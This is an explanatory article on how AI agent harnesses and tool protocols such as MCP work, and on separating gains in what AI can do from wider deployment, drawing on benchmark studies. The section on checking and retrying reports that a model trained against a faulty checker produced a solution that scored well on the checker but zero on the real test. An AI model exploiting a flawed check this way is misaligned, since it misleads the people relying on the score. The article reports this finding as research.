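# Raising what AI agents can do versus speeding their deployment: what harnesses and tool protocols change

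## Agents, harnesses and tool protocols

An AI agent is a language model that has tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, and works through a task in repeated steps of acting and observing the result. The model only takes in and produces text. Ordinary software around it, called a harness, supplies the tools, carries out the model's requests and determines when the work stops. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, in November 2024 and Claude Code, a harness for programming, in February 2025. Harnesses and protocols like these can change what AI systems can do, how widely people use them, or both. Anyone who wants to measure the pace of AI progress has to tell these effects apart.

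### What a language model does alone

A language model continues a piece of text. In *How coding agents work*, the software developer Simon Willison gives the example "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly complete with "mat". Larger models trained on more data complete harder texts in the same way, including a half-written line of Python. The model works with tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words. Software turns the prompt into tokens, the model produces new tokens one at a time, and software turns those back into text.

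A chatbot can hold a conversation largely because of the program around the model. The model keeps nothing between calls, so, as Willison explains, the chat program stores the whole exchange and resends it each time the user writes something. It formats the exchange as a script whose next line belongs to the assistant, and the model completes the script. If a user asks for code and then asks for a different library, the model can revise the code only because the earlier version is in the text it has just received.

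Under this arrangement, a model can write a good email but can't send it. It also has no access to today's prices or the contents of a company's database unless someone puts them in the prompt. Anthropic's *How tool use works* gives the general rule that a model can describe an action, such as updating a record, but only a tool can perform it. Plenty of useful work, such as translation and summarizing, needs no tools, which is why chatbots were useful before agents were.

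### Tool calls

A tool is a function that the surrounding software makes available to the model. A tool call is the model's written request to run that function. The prompt gives each tool's name, purpose and required inputs. When the model's output includes a request in the agreed format, the software runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input.

Willison illustrates this with a weather lookup. Instructions at the top of the prompt tell the model to end its reply with a specially marked line, naming a weather function and a city, whenever it needs a forecast. When a user asks about San Francisco, the model writes that line. The program finds it, probably with a simple text-matching rule, looks up the weather and adds "61°, Partly cloudy" to the prompt. The model can then answer the question, even though its training data could not have included that day's temperature.

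Commercial systems follow the same procedure with a stricter format. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) of OpenAI describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, works. Its main tool runs commands on the user's computer, and the tool's definition has fields for the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. To read a project's README file, the model outputs the tool's name and the command that prints the file. Codex runs the command and appends the request and the output to the prompt, linked by a shared ID.

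Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own." Every action passes through software that people can configure and that can block the action. For example, a user of Claude Code can require approval for file edits and shell commands. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, when the user denies a request, the model receives the rejection as the result of the tool call and typically tries something else or reports that it cannot proceed.

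The division of labor between model and harness is therefore clear while an agent is running, but less clear in how companies build them. Anthropic publishes standard definitions for a few common tools, such as one that runs shell commands, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that use exactly those definitions. Claude calls these tools more reliably than it would a custom tool that does the same job, so some of what looks like good harness design also comes from training.

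### Fixing a failing test

A single tool call does little, so the harness repeats tool calls to produce sustained work. Anthropic illustrates this with a small programming task, in which a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file contains part of a program's code, and the tests are short programs that run this code and check whether the result is what its programmers expect.

The harness first builds the context, all the text the model will work from. The user's request is a small part of it. Claude Code adds general instructions, tool definitions and, if the user has written one, a file of notes about the project. Bolin explains that Codex also inserts a description of which folders it may write to and when it must ask for permission.

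On the first pass, the model asks to run the project's tests. The harness runs them and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the context. The model then requests two files, the faulty code and its tests, and the harness reads both from the disk and adds their contents. On the third pass, the model requests an edit to the code and another run of the tests. The three tests that failed now pass. The model's fourth output is a sentence reporting the fix. Because it contains no tool call, the harness ends the job and gives the user the sentence and a record of what the run cost.

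The user never said which tests were failing or why. That information entered the context because the harness ran the tests, and the second run gave evidence that the edit had worked. A user with an ordinary chat window could have done the harness's work by hand, pasting in the error messages and the two files, copying the corrected code back and running the tests again. This would be tedious but possible for a task of four steps.

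Researchers had described the cycle well before the current products appeared. *ReAct*, a method that alternates a model's written reasoning with actions, formalized it, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026). The code can be short. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents a research prototype with a complete loop of 18 lines. Willison says a simple version takes a few dozen lines, but a good one takes much more work.

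Some of that work is managing the length of the session history. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness must send it the full history each time, and the history keeps growing. Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in answer to one message and exhaust the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in a single call. Codex and Claude Code both replace the older history with something shorter once it nears a limit. Claude Code uses a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a session may not survive it.

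The harness also needs rules for stopping. In the example, the run ended because the model produced text without a tool call. Runs usually end this way, but that depends entirely on the model's output, so developers add their own limits. Claude Code's loop accepts caps on the number of passes and on spending. With a cap of two passes, the run above would have ended after the harness read the files and before the model changed anything.

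*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness with four conditions for ending a run: the model calls a special completion tool, it replies without any tool call, three attempts in a row fail, or the number of passes reaches a set maximum. The harness also checks for repetition. If an identical tool call appears three times among the latest 20, the harness skips it and inserts a warning to try a different approach. A reply without a tool call is weak evidence of success, because in the simplest kind of loop it ends the run whether or not the tests pass.

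### Agent, harness and scaffold

People long used the word "agent" to mean different things. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, recalls gathering 211 definitions on Twitter and having a language model sort them into 13 groups. He settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. The goal implies that the loop should eventually stop.

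That definition excludes a chatbot that answers once and has no tools. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), also excludes fixed automation scripts, because they do not adapt when conditions change. It describes an agent based on a language model as a model paired with a harness. The model contributes understanding, reasoning and proposed actions. The harness determines what information reaches the model and which actions it may take, stores the state of the work, and checks for failures.

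Many researchers call the harness a scaffold, and the two words generally mean the same thing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines both as the system that enables a model to act as an agent. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also treat them as synonyms, along with "model wrappers". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for an agent's tools and the code that combines them with the model.

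Some sources distinguish the harness from the scaffolding. A glossary from the AI company Hugging Face, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction, placing the loop in the harness and access to tools in the scaffold. The distinction is useful to people who build training systems, but it matters little when asking what the surrounding software adds to a model, since the harness and scaffolding are both outside the model.

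An "evaluation harness" is the infrastructure that gives test tasks to an agent and grades the results, and it is separate from the agent's own harness. When a company publishes an agent's score on such a test, the score reflects both the model and the agent's harness, as Anthropic explicitly notes. A higher score may therefore come from a better model, better software around the same model, or both.

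### The arrival of MCP and Claude Code

A harness can only run the tools that someone has connected to it. When Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on November 25, 2024, every new data source required its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). A tool-connection protocol such as MCP replaces these connections with a shared format that lets any agent application find and call any outside tool or data source. The owner of a database can write one small program, called an MCP server, that every application supporting the protocol can use. MCP's developers compare it to a USB-C port, which lets many different devices share one kind of plug.

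MCP changes little for the model. The list of tools that Bolin reproduces from Codex includes a weather forecast tool from an MCP server alongside the built-in command tool, each with a name and a description. The agent runs the same loop with more tools available. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the nonprofit Linux Foundation.

Claude Code came out three months after MCP. Anthropic announced it on February 24, 2025, the same day it released a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). The harness was at first a limited research preview that developers ran from the command line. It could search and edit code, run tests and submit changes to the code-hosting site GitHub. In early testing, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, it completed in one pass some tasks that would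 normally take a person 45 minutes or more. Anthropic said one reason for the release was to learn how developers used Claude for coding, so that it could improve future models.

### More able, or more used?

When such software spreads, has AI become more able, or only more used?

The same model can be more able in one harness than in another. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 completed one of 50 tasks (2%) on SWE-Bench Mobile, a software engineering benchmark, in a harness called OpenCode, and six (12%) in another called Cursor. The test is small, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. But if no AI system could complete the additional tasks before, the better harness has added to what AI can do.

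An office calendar illustrates "more used". Suppose a model can already find a free hour for a meeting when someone pastes in a week of appointments. The office then connects the calendar through MCP, so the assistant can retrieve the appointments without any pasting, and thousands of other offices do the same. Far more people now get help with their schedules, and each saves some effort, but the model could already find the free hour before the calendar was connected.

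Everyday descriptions of these products blur the two cases. The developers of the Model Context Protocol promise "more capable AI applications", meaning applications that can reach a user's data and act on the user's behalf. The failing test in auth.ts is also harder to classify than it first appears. A person could have copied text to and from a chat window for four steps, but hardly anyone would do so for four hundred. At that length, it is no longer obvious whether the harness has saved labor or made a new task possible.

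## Two kinds of acceleration and how to tell them apart

Capability acceleration brings forward the date when an AI system can first do a task. Deployment acceleration brings existing abilities to more users, more connected systems or more unsupervised work sooner, without adding to what the best system can do. One product can have both effects, and either could explain a rise in completed work. Telling them apart requires an exact definition of what the best system can do.

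### The frontier as a maximum

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) expresses an agent's benchmark score as B(M, H), where M is the model and H is the harness. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, treats each pair of model and harness as a separate agent, so a new harness makes a new agent even if the model stays the same.

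Frontier capability is the best result that any available pair can achieve at a given cost:

F(t, c) = max B(M, H)

The maximum covers every model-harness pair that is available at time t and costs at most c per task. Capability acceleration makes F rise sooner. Deployment acceleration does not change F but increases the use of abilities at or below that level, through more users, more connected databases or more hours of unsupervised work.

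Because a benchmark score is an average, it is often clearer to consider one task at a time. Suppose an agent counts as able to do a task once it succeeds in at least half of its attempts. Each task then has a date when some pair of model and harness first reached that level. If a new harness moved that date from December to the previous June, it produced six months of capability acceleration for that task. If another system had already reached that level at the same cost, the new harness produced no capability acceleration for that task, regardless of how many people adopted it.

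The choice of threshold affects the answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, separates tasks that a model has practically no chance of solving within a compute budget from tasks that it solves reliably. Many tasks fall between these two groups. An agent that succeeds at a programming task 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 60 independent attempts about 95% of the time. If the task comes with good tests, a harness can pick out a successful attempt. Whether the agent "can do" the task then depends on whether the compute budget allows 60 attempts.

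Including cost also helps with the failing test in auth.ts. If a person does the copying by hand, their time is part of the cost. At two minutes a step, a four-step repair takes eight minutes, but a 400-step repair takes more than 13 hours. On most budgets, a harness therefore makes the longer repair newly possible, even with the same model.

### A better score below the frontier

A harness can improve one model's results without raising the best score available from any model. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks. GLM-5.1 solved 52.5% of them in a minimal harness and 56.5% in an improved one. But Kimi K2.6 solved 59.0% in the same improved harness, so GLM-5.1's gain did not raise the best score for anyone who already had Kimi K2.6 in that harness. The most elaborate harness did raise the best score, taking GLM-5.1 to 65.5%, the highest in the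 experiment.

That maximum covers only nine pairs, and the true frontier includes systems the experiment didn't test, some of them private. To find maximum capability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running each model in several scaffolds and taking the best result. Even this gives only a lower limit, since someone could build a better harness for the same model at any time.

A better harness for a model below the frontier may bring an ability to people who could not use the leading system, if the weaker model is cheaper or a company can run it on its own computers. This is deployment acceleration, even though the harness also raises the model's benchmark score.

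### Access and performance effects

Researchers drew a similar distinction before agents became common products. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) described two effects of reducing the data needed to train AI systems. The access effect is that more organizations can reach a given level of performance, because it requires less data. The performance effect is that a given amount of data produces a better system.

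Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, applied the same idea to the money that developers spend on computing power for training. In simplified form, their model is

p = f(i)

where i is the investment in dollars and p is the performance of the resulting model. The function f combines the price of hardware with the efficiency of training algorithms. As both improve, f shifts, and each dollar buys more performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

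A shift in f produces both effects at once. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. The large investor is the first to train a model with a new "Capability X". Falling costs later bring X within reach of the company and then the individual, but by then the same improvements have usually given the large investor something better. Only the large investor's gain raises the frontier, F. The other two also get better models for their money, but they are catching up.

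Both papers deal with the cost of training, so applying them to agents changes what counts as investment. Pilz and colleagues first assume that people can use only the models they train themselves. They later relax this assumption, because companies also offer models through products and through APIs, interfaces that let outside software send requests to a model. Most users of agents get their models in one of these ways. Their investment i is the price of running the agent, plus the time it takes to set it up and check its work.

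In the basic version of the model, an improvement in f also reaches everyone equally, but the benefits of harnesses are less even. Gundlach and colleagues compare most algorithmic advances to a rising tide, but they found that some scaffolds help certain AI models and hurt others. Publishing a good harness may therefore do nothing for people who use a different AI model. Access to agents can also widen without any change in cost or performance, as when an employer permits staff to connect an assistant to the office calendar. The access effect, as the two papers define it, does not cover this.

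Cheaper operation is a borderline case. In the strongest cases that Gundlach and colleagues found, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They compare this with roughly two years of ordinary progress, in which the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year. Such a switch gives no new ability to a user with plenty of money, but it may let a user with a small budget complete tasks that no system could previously do at that price. It can therefore raise F at a low cost limit without changing it at a high one. For questions about what AI can do at all, the relevant limit is the most that anyone would realistically spend.

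### Compute-equivalent gain

Neither effect puts a size on a particular technique. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for techniques that developers add after a model's main training, including tools, prompting methods and scaffolds. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. The calculation has four steps:

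1. Measure the performance p of a model that used training compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model with the same training compute C, this time with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model needs five times the training compute to do as well without the technique, the gain is 5. The calculation assumes that developers spend the training compute as efficiently as possible in every case.

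The published figures concern models from 2023 and earlier, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Toolformer, a small model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, math and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Toolformer also had a translation tool but showed no significant improvement on translation. GPT-3.5 with LATS, an agent method that explores possible solutions as branches of a tree, outperformed GPT-4 with basic prompting on a set of programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 10-fold, but LATS also used about 80 times as much compute to run.

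As the Toolformer results suggest, these gains are often narrow, whereas more training compute tends to improve a model across many tasks. The estimates are also rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from other papers, which often let them calculate only a lower limit. When they instead fitted a simple trend line to the results of one math model, they got a gain of 1.2 million on one benchmark, and they say some of their estimates from this method seem implausibly high.

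When an agent's task requires browsing the web or running a program, no amount of training compute can replace the tool, so C′ does not exist and the ratio is undefined. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another instead, though they had little data to do this.

Even a reliable compute-equivalent gain would not show whether a technique advances the frontier, because the gain can be very large for a technique that lets a small model match a bigger one already on the market. In the LATS comparison, only the weaker model used the agent method, so the result can't identify the best combination of model and method overall.

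### An example with invented numbers

Counting completed tasks doesn't separate the two kinds of acceleration either. In an invented example, an agent has 100,000 users, each of whom gives it 10 tasks, and it succeeds half the time. The company can raise the count either by doubling the number of users or by improving the agent so that it succeeds 60% of the time.

| Scenario | Attempts | Success rate | Completed tasks |
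|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 50% | 500,000 |
| Twice as many users | 2,000,000 | 50% | 1,000,000 |
| Better agent | 1,000,000 | 60% | 600,000 |

Doubling the users adds 500,000 completed tasks, five times as many as improving the agent does, but it makes no new task possible. Even if the new users bring requests that nobody had thought of, the agent could already have handled the ones it completes.

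The effect of the better agent depends on where the extra successes come from. If every task's chance of success rose from 50% to 60%, users will see fewer failures, but the agent could already do all of these tasks some of the time. If instead the agent used to always succeed at half the tasks and always fail at the other half, the additional 100,000 successes are tasks it had never completed. They are new for AI as a whole only if no other system could do them at a similar cost.

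Higher reliability can also create new abilities when a job has many steps. Tucker and colleagues give a formula for the average number of tasks a system completes before its first error, p/(1 − p), where p is now the chance of success on each task. Raising p from 50% to 60% increases that average only from 1 to 1.5, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% increases it from 99 to 999. Suppose a repair has four hundred steps that must all go right, errors are independent, and the agent can't correct them. With 99% reliability per step, the agent has less than a 2% chance of finishing. With 99.9%, it has about a 67% chance.

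### Four tests

An average score or a count of users is therefore not enough to classify a change. Four questions help:

1. Does the gain appear when the model is fixed?
2. Does the result exceed the best existing system?
3. Does the gain survive the next model?
4. Would the same result have come as soon anyway?

Comparing harnesses on the same model shows whether the harness caused an improvement. A developer who adopted Claude Code and Claude 3.7 Sonnet together, for example, could not tell which had helped. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, describe the same problem in agents that build machine-learning systems, where harness scores have risen while the models inside the harnesses have also improved. Their comparisons fix the model, the hardware and the time limit. Wang and colleagues also keep the tasks, the context window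 size and the software that runs the model the same.

The contents of the new harness also matter. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) distinguishes general scaffolding, such as a file system, from controllers that developers write for one environment. If a harness includes a detailed procedure for a certain game or website, its higher score partly reflects what the programmers knew about that environment. The improvement on that task is real, but it may not carry over to others.

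Comparing a system with the best existing one shows whether it adds a new ability or spreads an old one more widely. The comparison has to include other models and harnesses at the same cost. A famous product may fail this test. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the evaluation organization METR found that neither product outperformed METR's default scaffolds on the length of tasks that two leading models could complete. Passing the test on one benchmark is evidence only about the tasks in that benchmark.

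New models show how long a harness's contribution lasts. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) warns that a harness suited to one model may not suit the next, and *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that gains from complex harnesses generally shrink as models improve. A gain that disappears was still capability acceleration if it raised the frontier in the meantime. Suppose a harness enables a model to complete a task in January, and a new model completes the same task in July with a minimal harness. The January harness made the task possible six months earlier. If it also helps the July model do more than it can with the minimal harness, its effect continues.

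The hardest question is whether the result would have come as soon anyway, because nobody can observe the alternative. Whether something counts as "acceleration" depends most on the answer. What others were doing at the time can provide some evidence. In an experiment with versions of GPT-4, METR (2024) found that OpenAI's additional training had raised success on a set of agent tasks by 26 percentage points. METR's later work on prompting, tools and action selection added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. The models are old and METR called the results inconclusive, but they illustrate why a harness builder's gain may be short-lived. If the model's developer was about to deliver a similar improvement through training, the harness only made it available sooner, by however long the developer would have taken.

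The same reasoning applies to deployment. If a million people adopt an agent that connects to their files, but would otherwise have adopted a competitor's version three months later, the product accelerated their use by three months. Crediting the product with all million users would greatly overstate its effect.

### Whether "existing capability" has a meaning

Deployment acceleration is supposed to spread abilities that models already have, but nobody can observe what a model can do without some harness, even if it is only a chat window. This could undermine the whole distinction, because a tester with a poor harness may conclude that an ability is missing and then credit the next harness with creating it. Zhang and colleagues consider a related objection, that dividing credit between model and harness is artificial because people always use the two together. They accept this as a description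 of products in use, but reply that anyone who wants to compare models still has to isolate the model's contribution, and so has to disclose the harness.

A common answer to the objection is that the abilities are already in the model and a harness only brings them out. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or direct steering of the model can elicit, from absent ones, which require training. Guo and colleagues similarly write that stronger models raise the limit on what an agent can do, while harness design determines how much of that capability becomes completed work. On this view, better harnesses would move AI systems closer to a limit that only training can raise.

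In some cases, however, a harness can add computing power that the model lacks on its own. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) shows this with a theoretical example that resembles a map of one-way roads. The model can only check whether a road leads directly from one town to another. The harness queries the model about many pairs of towns and records which places it has reached, until it can determine whether any route connects two distant towns. Under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, a model of fixed depth and reasonable size cannot solve this problem for every map in a single pass, or even after a short chain of written reasoning.

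Gai and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 43.6% of a set of competition math problems in a harness that called it 85 times per problem. When they trained the same model to imitate the harness's work in a single run, its accuracy leveled off near 36%. A 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap after the same kind of training. Calling the harness's contribution "elicitation" would be misleading here, since the smaller model never matched the harness's accuracy alone. The result also explains why such a gain could disappear when a larger model becomes available.

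The definition of F avoids the problem by attributing abilities to pairs of a model and a harness. An ability exists when some available pair can perform the task at the stated cost. It is more useful to count a pair as available only if someone has built it and can run it, because if every harness that anyone could have written counted, no new harness would ever be capability acceleration. Under this rule, F will sometimes jump because a programmer has found a better way to use an old model. That is appropriate when dating abilities, since nobody could have used the ability before.

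The line between model and harness may move. In *Language Models will be Scaffolds* (2026), Alex Zhang expects that the language models people use in the near future will be what are now called scaffolds. If a company sells the model and harness together through one interface, outsiders will no longer be able to keep the model fixed while they change the harness. They could still compare the complete system with the best alternative at the same price, and ask how much later its abilities would otherwise have arrived.

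## How a harness changes what a fixed model can do

When a model's weights are fixed, a harness can change only the text the model receives and what happens to the text it produces, but that can be enough to turn failure into success. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on questions that take two searches of a text collection to answer. One question concerned the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness restated the question as its second search query. In 128 runs it never retrieved the passage on George Litto, and the model reported that the texts did not mention the producer. An improved harness instead searched for the name found in the first search. It retrieved the passage in 125 of 128 runs, and the model answered correctly in 122.

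### The harness as a controller

Zhang and colleagues explain such cases with ideas from control theory, the study of systems that use feedback to stay on course. In their account, the language model is a policy, a rule that takes in a description of the situation and produces an action, with some randomness. The harness is the controller. It prepares the description, carries out the action and updates the record of the work. In symbols,

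aₜ ~ π( · | c(sₜ))

where sₜ is the state of the work at step t, c is the harness's procedure for turning that state into a prompt, π is the model and aₜ is the resulting action. The model never receives sₜ, only c(sₜ). In the *Blow Out* example, the original harness left out the one passage that mattered.

Context drift is the loss of relevant information from the prompt as a run goes on. Suppose an agent reads at step 3 that a program must accept negative numbers, but the harness has dropped that line by step 90. The model may then break the requirement because the prompt no longer mentions it. Zhang and colleagues formally define drift as the statistical distance between the prompt's current and initial contents. This measure is rough because the prompt also changes when an agent moves on from a bug report to the faulty file. They suggest a more practical measure, the share of relevant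 files, tests and constraints that the prompt still contains.

Control lag is the number of steps from when the harness detects a fault, such as a failed command, to when the model receives a correction. During a long lag, the model may keep building on an edit that never took effect. The measure excludes faults that the harness never detects, though these may do the most damage.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from this account that no model upgrade can replace missing feedback. They concede that a better model causes fewer faults, but argue that the response to a fault depends on the harness. Their experiment can't settle this, because they chose three models of similar strength and measured neither drift nor lag.

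*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in 176 experimental settings, using SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks). When the context window held only 32,000 tokens and the harness did nothing to shorten the history, the largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, solved 6.4% of the SWE-bench issues, while the 30B version solved 9.4%. Most runs ran out of room in the context window. When the harness summarized old history, the large model solved 58.4%.

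With a 128,000-token window, however, the large model solved 59.8% without history management, more than twice the small model's best result with history management. Strong models also create some of their own feedback. Fan and colleagues found that the two strongest models kept testing their edits, often more than necessary, when the harness gave them no plan. A better model can therefore make up for a poor harness in many respects, but not when the harness ends the run too early or leaves out information the model cannot get elsewhere.

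### Five parts added to a minimal harness

*Beyond the Model* tests the parts of a harness separately. Its experiments start from mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness in which the model works through shell commands, and add five parts to make a version called NanoHarness:

- File tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files.
- Context compression, which shortens the session history.
- A planning list, which the model writes and updates.
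- Subagents, which are separate runs of a model that handle part of the job.
- Skills, which are written instructions that the model can load when it needs them.

The test was ProgramBench, in which an agent writes a program from scratch to match the behavior of an existing one that it can run. The table shows how two models' scores (in percentage points) and prompt token counts changed. Subagents have two rows because the experiments included both general and task-specific ones.

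| Added to the minimal harness | Score, Qwen3.7-Max | Score, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Prompt tokens, Qwen | Prompt tokens, DeepSeek |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 | +8% | +19% |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 | −54% | −77% |
| Planning list | small gain | small gain | +21% | +4% |
| Skills | small gain | larger gain | +13% | +3% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 | +7% | −10% |
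| General subagents | loss | loss | +10% | +52% |
| All parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 | +16% | +7% |

The combination raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.88 to 50.25 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.14 to 51.35. For Qwen, the separate gains from file tools and task-specific subagents add up to 10.48 points, more than the 7.37 points gained from the combination, so the parts either overlap or interfere with each other.

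Two of the tasks show how the agent spent its effort differently in the two harnesses, even though the model's weights were the same. To reproduce jq, a program for processing data files, the agent in the minimal harness ran the original 133 times to see how it behaved, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness, it ran the original only 43 times and passed 68%. With calcurse, a calendar program, the agent in the minimal harness checked the original's behavior too little, only three times before writing its version, which passed 62% of the tests. In NanoHarness, it checked 45 times and passed 75%.

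These runs had a limit of 300 steps instead of the benchmark's usual 1,000, so parts that prevent wasted steps may have helped more than they would have under the full limit.

### Context and tools

Fan and colleagues compared several ways to keep the session history within the context window. The harness can replace old tool outputs with short placeholders, keep the originals in storage so the model can retrieve them, or have the model summarize older events.

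Averaged over four models, these methods raised SWE-bench Verified scores by 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window but only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. The share of unmanaged runs that overflowed the window fell from 78.7% to 8.7% over the same range, which explains most of the difference. The cheapest method used placeholders first and wrote summaries only if the history was still too long. Storing the originals brought no improvement, and in more than half of the settings that offered this feature, no model used it.

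Compressing the history does harm on ProgramBench, where an agent writing a whole program has to remember many small requirements and a shortened history may omit the one it needs. Qwen also stopped after an average of 62 steps with compression, compared with 104 without it.

Fan and colleagues compared a full set of file and search tools with a shell alone, which can do the same work through typed commands. The full set raised Nemotron-3 30B's success by 15.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and 10.1 on Terminal-Bench. With only the shell, the model kept calling tools it had learned in training but which were missing from this harness. Such calls ended 66% of these runs on Terminal-Bench.

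The 550B model did better with the shell alone than with the full set of tools. It scored 3.6 points higher on SWE-bench and 5.6 points higher on Terminal-Bench, at 53% and 30% lower cost, probably because it could combine several operations in one command. A model's strength does not fully explain whether extra tools help, since Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 23.2 points higher on SWE-bench with the full set but 6.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench. The full set also included automatic checks on edited files, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the tools.

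### Plans, skills and subagents

The model writes a planning list, and the harness stores it and puts the current version into each prompt, so the goal stays visible as the history grows. This helped Nemotron-3 30B keep working. Without a plan, its typical SWE-bench run lasted five turns, and 69% of runs ended before it had edited anything. With a plan, the typical run lasted 40 turns, and the model's success rate rose from 13.6% to 25.2%. The 550B model and Mistral gained no accuracy. Planning cut their SWE-bench costs by about 30%, mainly by stopping them from repeatedly checking finished work, but their success rates also fell slightly.

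Skills are written procedures for specialist tasks. The prompt lists their titles, and the harness inserts the full text only when the model requests it. *Harness^2* (2026) notes that this keeps the procedures from using up tokens on tasks that don't need them. The drawback is that the model has to recognize when a skill would help. NanoHarness's skills include diagnosing failed builds and testing unusual inputs.

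A subagent receives a description of part of the job, works in its own context window and returns only a report. The main agent gets the findings without all the intermediate output but loses any detail the report omits. In NanoHarness, subagents with general roles, such as architecture design and code generation, lowered the scores. The helpful subagents analyzed the original program's behavior, compared it with the new version and reviewed the final submission. These roles closely match what ProgramBench requires.

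### Checking and retrying

A checker examines the model's proposed action or finished work and either accepts it or returns an error. Zhang and colleagues examined the logs of their most elaborate harness to see why it succeeded where a simpler one had failed. The simpler harness sometimes accepted a change that fixed one test but broke others, or counted a command that had run no tests as evidence of success. The more elaborate harness flagged these problems before submission, so the same model could correct them.

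How much retrying helps depends heavily on how well the attempts are checked. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three models five independent attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. When each model chose its own best attempt, average success rose from 68.2% to 72.3%. Using the benchmark's tests to choose raised it from 67.6% to 82.0%. Such tests are often missing outside a benchmark, so the larger gain applies mainly to work that has a dependable test.

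A faulty check can be worse than no check. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that also trained the model. The task was to pack circles into a square, but the checker ignored overlaps and the square's edges. The model produced an arrangement that scored 35.5 on the checker and zero on the real test. Even accurate checks use up steps and may leave too few for a long task.

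### Searching for better harnesses automatically

Developers usually improve a harness by reading the records of failed runs and changing the code. *Meta-Harness*, a system by Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), gives this work to a coding agent. The search goes as follows:

1. The system runs a few existing harnesses on a set of search tasks and saves their code, scores and full records.
2. A coding agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6, looks through these files for the causes of failures.
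3. The agent writes one or more new harnesses.
4. The system checks that each new harness runs, tries it on the search tasks and saves the results with the others.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, typically 20 times, the system evaluates the best harnesses on the final test.

On text classification, the median harness scored 50.0% when the coding agent could read the full records, 34.9% when it got scores and summaries, and 34.6% when it got only scores. A summary may leave out the early choice that caused a later failure.

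On new examples from the same classification datasets, the selected harness scored 48.6%, 7.7 points higher than the best hand-designed one, while adding less than a quarter as much context. On 200 olympiad-level math problems, a harness that retrieved solved examples improved five models' scores by an average of 4.7 points. Most of that gain came from retrieval in general, since an ordinary keyword search scored only 1.3 points lower.

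On Terminal-Bench 2, the discovered harness scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built harness that the search started from. Another harness was reported to score 81.8% with the same model, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that result from the public code. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, the discovered harness scored 37.6%, compared with the previous best of 35.5%.

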